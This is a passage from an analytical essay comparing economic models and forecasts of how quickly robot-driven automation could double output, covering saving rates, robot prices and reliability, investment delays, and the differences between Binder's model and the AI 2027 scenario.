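where $K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ is the number of workers and $B$ is the output of each worker. $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With $A$ fixed, the number of machines compounds at a steady rate. If inventions raise $A$, growth accelerates, and the robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

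How fast this goes depends heavily on saving. If owners save a share $s$ of output and a share $d$ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at

$$g_K = sA - d$$

In Jones and Tonetti's March calibration, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so $A$ would be 0.4 if robots needed no more capital per dollar of output than today's economy uses. With their 5% depreciation and 20% saving rate, the stock of machines would grow 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year. If owners saved everything, it would grow 35% a year. Full automation therefore produces an explosion only if owners also reinvest far more than people do now or the machines keep improving.

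Land and natural resources slow this growth but need not stop it. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource that earns a constant share of income, and the steady growth rate becomes

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{\text{share of income going to fixed resources}}$$

where $g_A$ is the rate of technological progress. Before automation, labour is fixed as well, and the fixed inputs together earn about 67% of income. After it, only natural resources are fixed, at about 5%. Growth rises 13-fold, which would turn 2% a year into 27%, a doubling time of about two and a half years. If resources earned 10%, growth would reach only about 13%. Resources now earn less than 5% of income, and that share hasn't been rising noticeably.

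Without new technology, fixed resources would eventually stop growth, but not soon. With a 5% resource share, an economy with ten times as many machines gets about 11% less output from each one. For the first few doublings, this loss is small compared with the effect of saving.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines make more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. This weak link does not slow the growth of the machine stock. If capital earned a third of income in the consumer sector, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor there were one, a machine stock growing at 0.6 a year would make consumption grow at 0.2 a year. If the elasticity were lower, consumption growth would depend on how fast people's own work improved, and GDP growth could be modest even while factories, mines and power stations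 kept doubling.

*Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) finds that labour's share of income falls to zero if robots can replicate themselves, some households are patient enough to keep saving, and consumers don't shift their spending towards human services as they get richer.

### Rising wages as a trigger

Trammell and Korinek also trace an argument to a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, and a machine that can do any worker's job becomes worth building even if its price never falls. In Trammell and Korinek's version, this happens when

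$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \text{price of a robot that replaces one worker}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, about a third, so capital per worker has to exceed half the robot's price. The United States has roughly $300,000 of capital per worker. Robots that could do any job would therefore be worth building today if they cost less than about $600,000 each and lasted as long as other equipment.

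The condition gives a start date for robot-driven growth if a robot that can do any worker's job is possible but expensive. If the robot cost $10 million, capital per worker would have to reach $5 million, which would take about 140 years at 2% growth. If the robot's price also fell 10% a year, the wait would be 23 years. At the prices in the payback calculations, $30,000 to $100,000, the condition is already met many times over. Robot-driven growth is delayed because nobody can yet buy such a robot.

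### A simulator with no separate robots

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates a feedback loop between investment and automation. Investment in chips and research adds computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment. In the model, a planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest. Users can make the planner uncertain, which would tend to lower investment. Expanding factories quickly costs extra, and users can add a resource in fixed supply.

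GATE is a tool for running scenarios, so its growth and investment paths reflect the settings a user chose. It places every task on a single scale according to the computing power the task needs, and *GATE* lists the missing distinction between manual and cognitive tasks among its limitations. This simplification matters especially for robots, because in the model they can do a task as soon as there is enough computing power, even if the necessary hands, joints or training data don't exist yet. A user could add a delay by raising the computing power required for full automation, but its length would be the user's own guess.

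GATE also offers two extreme assumptions about displaced workers, that they all move to tasks machines can't yet do or that they all stop working for good. In the furniture workshop, output at an elasticity of 0.5 can reach 4 if the designers become carpenters but only 2 if they don't.

### When machines can pay for machines

Investment in a real economy depends on people choosing to save, whereas a planner can order it directly. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, the economists Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman ask when the owners of machines save enough to keep automation going without workers' savings, a point they call breakaway.

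Before breakaway, automation can undermine itself. Robots reduce wages, workers save less, and the money for the next robots may run short. Afterwards, income from machines and AI covers both upkeep and further automation. If owners receive a share $m$ of national income and save a fraction $s$ of it, and automation needs investment worth a share $i$ of output, breakaway requires

$$m\,s \ge i$$

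If automation required investing 20% of output and capital owners saved 30% of their income, they would have to receive two-thirds of all income. They received about 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's data. If they saved half their income, they would need only 40%, slightly less than their 2023 share.

Edhan and Hellman show that further automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. Suppose output is 100 and automation needs 20 in savings. Owners get 50 and save 30% of it, or 15, which is too little. If robots then take over more work inefficiently, output falls to 95, but owners get 70 and save 21, which is enough.

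The model gives a condition for breakaway but no date. It also does not determine how fast the economy would grow afterwards, because an economy could finance slow automation indefinitely. A rapid build-out is much harder to finance. If it took half of GDP, as in some of Binder's cases, owners who receive 42% of income could not pay for it even if they consumed nothing. Workers, governments or foreign lenders would have to supply the rest until the owners' share of income had grown.

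### Whether full automation can be assumed

Binder's complaint that economists asked about AGI mostly "deny the premise" fits some work but not economists in general. His example is a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, which he says effectively assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. The complaint is fair there, and partly fair for Jones and Tonetti's past-pattern case, which assumes machines improve no faster relative to people than they did before AI. But Trammell and Korinek accept the premise and conclude growth would accelerate dramatically, and Jones opens his slides by asking what would happen if machines could do every task.

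Economists reply that full automation still has to be demonstrated. Jones argues that growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. He points out in his slides that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they raced across a desert in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about Jones's work, the effects on total growth could look modest for a couple of decades even if AI advances rapidly.

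Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. But the elasticity of substitution can't explain why Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti. Binder's input-output tables use fixed recipes, which amounts to an elasticity of zero, a harsher assumption than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. His economy still doubles in about a year because machines can make more of every input, including the workers. A low elasticity slows growth only if the economy can't make more of some input.

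The dispute is therefore about which tasks would stay human and whether factories need them. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that people will probably do for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring an old building. Only the last has much to do with building a factory. Their model measures total income, which all four tasks limit. Binder measures physical output, and he is right that most of these tasks don't matter for that.

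Even so, a few factory tasks that machines could not do would eventually stop Binder's explosion too. He allows for twentyfold growth if people still have to do one task in twenty, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then, but he offers no evidence about how long that would take. If the last tasks were like the night-shift repairs at a chip plant, four years could be too short.

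Binder makes a good case that physical output would grow very quickly once machines could do every task in the industrial loop and owners reinvested most of the proceeds, but he doesn't show when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti show that automation at its historical pace would hardly change growth for decades, even if growth eventually became explosive. That result depends on AI keeping to the historical pace, which they haven't established, and their fast scenario already departs from it.

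Someone could accept most of Jones and Tonetti's model and still forecast explosive growth by expecting the last tasks to be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) comes close to this position. It calls much of a talk by Jones sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

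## How the start date responds to each assumption

Economists who use the same growth model can still disagree by decades about when growth would speed up, because they expect machines to take over the last tasks at different times. Forecasts that use other methods differ in many assumptions at once, which makes their headline figures hard to compare.

| | Davidson and Hadshar | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, steady growth | Binder, changeover | Denain and Rivière | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti, past pattern |
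|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Payback times | Input-output tables | Input-output tables with a planner | Past surges and parts supply | Dated scenario | Growth model |
| What counts as the start | Robots replace AI-directed workers | Full automation, ideal mix of industries | Full automation, today's mix of industries | Sudden demand for capable robots | Special zones build robots | No single start |
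| AI date | None | None | None | None (demand surge at end of 2027) | December 2027 | None |
| What robots can do | Any manual job | Any manual job | Any manual job | Most manual tasks | Superintelligence designs and directs them | Machines take over tasks gradually |
| Robot cost | $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Not used | Not given | Not used |
| Factory build time | Under a year | About a year | About a year | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Months, by converting car plants | Not used |
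| Share of output invested | All | All | Half | Money is no limit | Most | A fifth |
| Technology | Frozen at first, then improving | Frozen | Frozen | Today's designs | Improving | Improving at the past pace |
| What doubles | Robots | All output | Electricity and other utilities | Humanoids made per year | Output of the zones | National income |
| First doubling | About a year | 14 months | 4.3 years | About 9 months | Under a year | About 30 years |
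| Later doublings | Faster | 14 months | 2.3 years, then faster | 5–7 months | About a year without outside trade, perhaps weeks eventually | Faster only if machines take over nearly every task |

Only Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast a date for AI. Every forecast of a doubling within a few years assumes capable robots, although robot ability is one of the things forecasters disagree about most. The doubling times are also for six different quantities.

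### A sum with four terms

Splitting the calendar into stages makes it possible to change one assumption at a time:

date of first doubling = date of human-level AI + delay until robots are capable + time to first capacity + time to first doubling

The first three terms add up to the start date, when the first new factories open. The last term is the time the whole economy then takes to double its output. The ranges below come from separate forecasts, and their sum is an illustration rather than anyone's prediction. Each row changes one term and keeps the others at their central values, which put the start in 2034 and the first doubling in 2038.

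| Term | Early | Central | Late | First doubling if early | First doubling if late | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of human-level AI | 2028 | 2030 | 2050 | 2036 | 2058 | 22 years |
| Delay until robots are capable | None | 3 years | 10 years | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years |
| Time to first capacity | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years | 2037 | 2041 | 3.5 years |
| Time to first doubling | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 6.7 years | 2036 | 2040 | 4.3 years |

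The AI dates range from 2028, the rounded Metaculus median for weakly general AI, to the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The 2030 date was Kokotajlo's median, in his AXRP interview, for AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The zero delay follows from Binder's argument that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. The three-year delay is close to the gap between 2030 and August 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expect robots that can build a small house. The late value assumes that robots lack dexterity for a decade.

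Factories determine the early and central estimates of the time to first capacity, and electricity supply determines the late estimate. According to Knowledge Problem's essay *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, large power transformers now take two to four years to arrive, and new high-voltage lines often take seven to ten years or more. Robot makers could avoid the wait for power lines by building next to a power station, but they would still need transformers.

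The times to first doubling come from Binder's model of the changeover. The shortest is for no construction lag and almost unlimited saving, and the longest is for a one-year lag with 30% of GDP invested. The central value already includes half a year in which no new capacity opens, so the sum may count up to six months twice.

If the terms are independent, the date of the first doubling has a range of about 25 years, the square root of the sum of the squared spreads. The range would be 40 years, from late 2030 to 2070, only if the terms were all early or all late together, with none offsetting the others. Knowing the date of human-level AI would cut the 25-year range to about 11 years, while knowing the robot delay would cut it only to about 23.

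Timothy Lee's estimates would change that ranking. If AI reaches human cognitive ability in ten years, his medians imply another 20 to 30 years before anyone builds a robot with human abilities. Using 25 years as the late value for the robot delay would put the first doubling in 2060, and the delay would then matter more than the date of AI. One person's estimate deserves less weight than a panel's median, but the AI date matters most only if Lee is too pessimistic about robots.

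The date of human-level AI and the delay after it aren't fully independent either. If human-level AI took until 2050, engineers would have had 20 more years to improve robots, and the delay might be close to zero. An early AI date would leave more robotics work to do. On Metaculus, the forecast date for a robot that can build a computer has recently moved earlier by only about two-thirds as much as the date for weakly general AI. If that ratio held, human-level AI in 2028 instead of 2030 would make the first doubling about 16 months earlier, not two years.

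Even a firm date for early human-level AI would leave some uncertainty about what followed. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

Better production methods would shorten only the last term. Binder expects them to allow growth rates of 1 to 2 a year. At those rates, the one-equation version of the changeover puts the first doubling at 1.9 to 3.2 years, compared with 4.5 years at a rate of 0.6. That is one to three years sooner, which is a small difference next to the uncertainty about AI, but the higher rate would greatly increase output in the following decade.

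### Robots that leave some tasks to people

If robots that can do 95% of factory work are enough to begin, the start date moves earlier, because they should arrive before robots that can do all of it. Metaculus forecasters expect robots that can assemble furniture to arrive in November 2029, almost three years before robots that can build a house. If factories could manage with the simpler robots, the central delay of three years would roughly disappear.

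Full automation would therefore be the wrong test for when growth starts. Binder estimates that if people still did one task in 20, they would limit growth only after production had grown twentyfold.

Production would take much longer to rise twentyfold during the changeover than in steady growth. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the first two doublings take 6.6 years. If later doublings take about two years each, the whole rise takes roughly 11 years. That would give engineers over a decade to automate the last 5% of the work, with far more AI to help them.

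The twentyfold figure assumes that every freed worker can do the remaining tasks. If those tasks are specialist repairs that only a tenth of the freed workers can learn, the share of workers doing repairs could rise from 5% to 14.5%, and production could grow only 2.9-fold. Production would reach that limit after five or six years. Growth would then depend on how quickly the repairers improved, which is the slow growth that Jones and Tonetti expect when people keep essential tasks. Training time could therefore matter as much as the number of remaining tasks.

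If there were no dexterous robots for ten years, the start would be in 2041. This assumes that factories keep using methods designed for human hands, which Binder argues they wouldn't have to do. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. A factory without people could also bolt a tool directly to a robot's arm, so nothing would have to grip it. He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but that programming each movement in advance was expensive.

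This is a good reason to expect the delay to vary between industries. A company could design a new battery plant around simple grippers, but redesigning thousands of existing suppliers would take years, even if AI did all the drawings. In the meantime, AI could direct people doing manual work, so output could still grow a great deal.

### How fast robots are improving

Most of the published figures on robots' ability in 2026 are single measurements, so they are of little use for estimating the rate of improvement. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), a chapter of a Stanford University report on ten technologies, describes some humanoids as ready for simple assembly and inspection. It predicts that they will soon work near trained factory workers, but says major technical problems must be solved before they can safely work around the public. Its chart of these stages has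 no dates and comes from Agility, which sells humanoids.

Training data may limit progress. The largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a complete recording of one task. Another collection has 92,000 episodes but covers only 86 tasks. Developers train a leading language model on about 15 trillion words or pieces of words. Episodes and words aren't directly comparable, but robot data is clearly scarce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects simulation to help only partly, because simulated environments often miss the unpredictability of real ones.

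Epoch AI's review found robots typically three to ten times slower than people, a gap that would take 1.6 to 3.3 doublings in speed to close. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If speed improves at the same rate, which is unproven, robots would match human speed roughly between 2028 and 2040. UBTech's productivity target for 2027 would mean a doubling time of about 8 to 18 months, but it is only a company's target.

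Reliability is harder to project. At Aitu's 97% success rate, a robot that did one task a minute would fail about every half-hour. If each failure took a minute to clear, one person could look after about 30 robots, and people would do about 3% of the work. If each took half an hour, every robot would need its own attendant and the factory would save no labour. Repair time therefore matters as much as the failure rate, but manufacturers rarely publish it.

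Running without attendants would require much better robots. A robot doing one task a minute around the clock does about 10,000 tasks a week, so one failure a week means a failure rate of 0.01%, about 300 times lower than Aitu's. Reaching that rate would take just over eight halvings, which would end around 2034 if the rate halved every year and around 2030 if it halved every six months. There seems to be no good data on which pace is more realistic.

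### A tenfold rise in the price of robots

If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, Binder's steady doubling time would lengthen only from 10.5 to 18 months, because a growing economy mostly has to reproduce buildings, machines and power stations.

A company buying its first robots compares the price of a robot with the wages it saves. If an early robot works around the clock at 40% of human productivity, its work is worth about $105,000 a year at $30 an hour. A $30,000 robot then pays for itself in three and a half months, but a $300,000 robot takes almost three years. Smaller manufacturers typically want their money back within one or two years, according to NIST, so they would buy only the cheaper robot. A tenfold rise in price could therefore leave the first sellers with few customers, even though the steady economy would still grow quickly.

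The price would have to fall to about $210,000 for a robot to pay for itself in two years. If costs fall 20% each time total production doubles, as they did for solar panels, that takes 1.6 doublings. At the recent pace of humanoid production, this would delay the start by less than a year. If production doubled only every two years because few companies were buying, the delay would be about three years. Research laboratories, governments and entertainment companies already buy robots without expecting them to replace workers, and their purchases could help support manufacturers in the meantime.

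Prices in 2024 were already near this threshold. Stanford Emerging Technology Review gives average selling prices for humanoids of up to $200,000. At $200,000, payback would take just under two years on the same assumptions, before installation costs. Cheaper computing would also help. Binder expects that even if the first human-level AI cost as much as a human worker, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. High initial costs would then matter most for the robot's body, which gets cheaper more slowly than software.

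### Investors who wait for proof

In the one-equation version of the changeover, cutting investment from 13% of GDP to 1% delays the first doubling by only about four years, because the sector grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Reinvestment can't make up for a delay in starting the sector, because there is no output to reinvest until it exists.

Small pilot projects hardly shorten the time until output doubles. Suppose investors put 0.1% of GDP a year into automated factories for two years, see that they work, and then invest 13% a year. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the pilot factories would be worth about 0.4% of GDP after two years. Output would then double in 4.47 years, compared with 4.50 without the pilots. The pilots would save about 11 days, but waiting two years to invest heavily would delay the doubling by almost two years.

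Delays from caution could also add up along the supply chain. Robot makers might wait a year to see whether a pilot factory works, gear makers another year to see whether robot orders last, and machine-tool makers a third year to see whether gear makers expand. Three years of waiting delays the first doubling about as much as cutting investment from 13% of GDP to 2%. A government or a very large company could avoid these delays by ordering from all the suppliers at once, as governments did in wartime.

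The AI boom suggests that some investors build well before demand is proven. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology firms are spending so much on capital equipment that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in proportion. But these firms are among the richest in the world, and a gear maker that expanded too early could not absorb the loss as easily. Robot makers may therefore expand after a short wait, while their suppliers wait much longer.

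### Why *AI 2027* and Binder disagree about the first doubling

The zones in *AI 2027* double their output in under a year by buying from the human economy, while the first doubling in Binder's model takes about four years. Much of this disagreement disappears when the doubling times are for the same quantity.

The one-equation version makes this easy to check. When the new sector is $t$ years old, the time it needs to double again is

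$$d = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(2 - e^{-gt}\right)$$

This formula doesn't include the share of GDP that the old economy supplies. A larger share makes the sector bigger at every date but doesn't change how fast the sector doubles. The table uses a growth rate of 0.6, investment of 13% of GDP, and three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output.

| Years since the sector began | Its output compared with the old economy's | Time until it doubles again |
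|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 5 months |
| 1 | 6% | 7 months |
| 2 | 17% | 11 months |
| 3 | 36% | 12 months |
| 4.5 | 100% | 13 months |

After one year, the sector is doubling in seven months rather than the 14 it would take on its own, which is the effect Kokotajlo and colleagues describe. Total output has risen by only 6% by then, and it takes another three and a half years to double. Both claims can therefore be true of the same economy. Binder himself expects the new sector to grow rapidly from a low base while overall production takes several years to double.

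The forecasts still differ on how long the old economy could keep supplying the new one. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the zones to need their own raw materials and energy once they are as large as the human economy, and to have built large numbers of mining robots and solar panels by then. Binder's figures suggest that shortages would begin much sooner. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery is 1.1% of American output today and 17.1% in an economy growing at its maximum rate. All of today's machinery output would therefore support a maximum-growth sector only about 6% as large as the American economy. Today's metals output would support one about 9% as large, and today's construction output one about 24% as large.

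On the path in the table, the sector would outgrow America's machinery makers after about a year and its metal producers a few months later. This calculation uses today's prices and leaves out imports. With trade, zones in both the United States and China could buy from Chinese industry, which makes far more steel and machinery than American industry does. They could also convert car plants to make machine tools, as they do in the scenario. Trade therefore helps most in the first year or two, and after that the zones have to make most of their own machines.

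Some of the difference in speed remains after these adjustments. If robot output in *AI 2027* doubled during 2029, there would be about 20 million new robots two years after superintelligence. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation. A twofold difference is not surprising, because *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent managers and new robot designs, whereas Binder assumes 2017 production methods.

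Changing the definition of the start moves the date by about as much as changing any assumption about factories. The central calculation gives 2034 if the start is when a small automated sector begins to build its own successors, and 2038 if it is when the whole economy has doubled.
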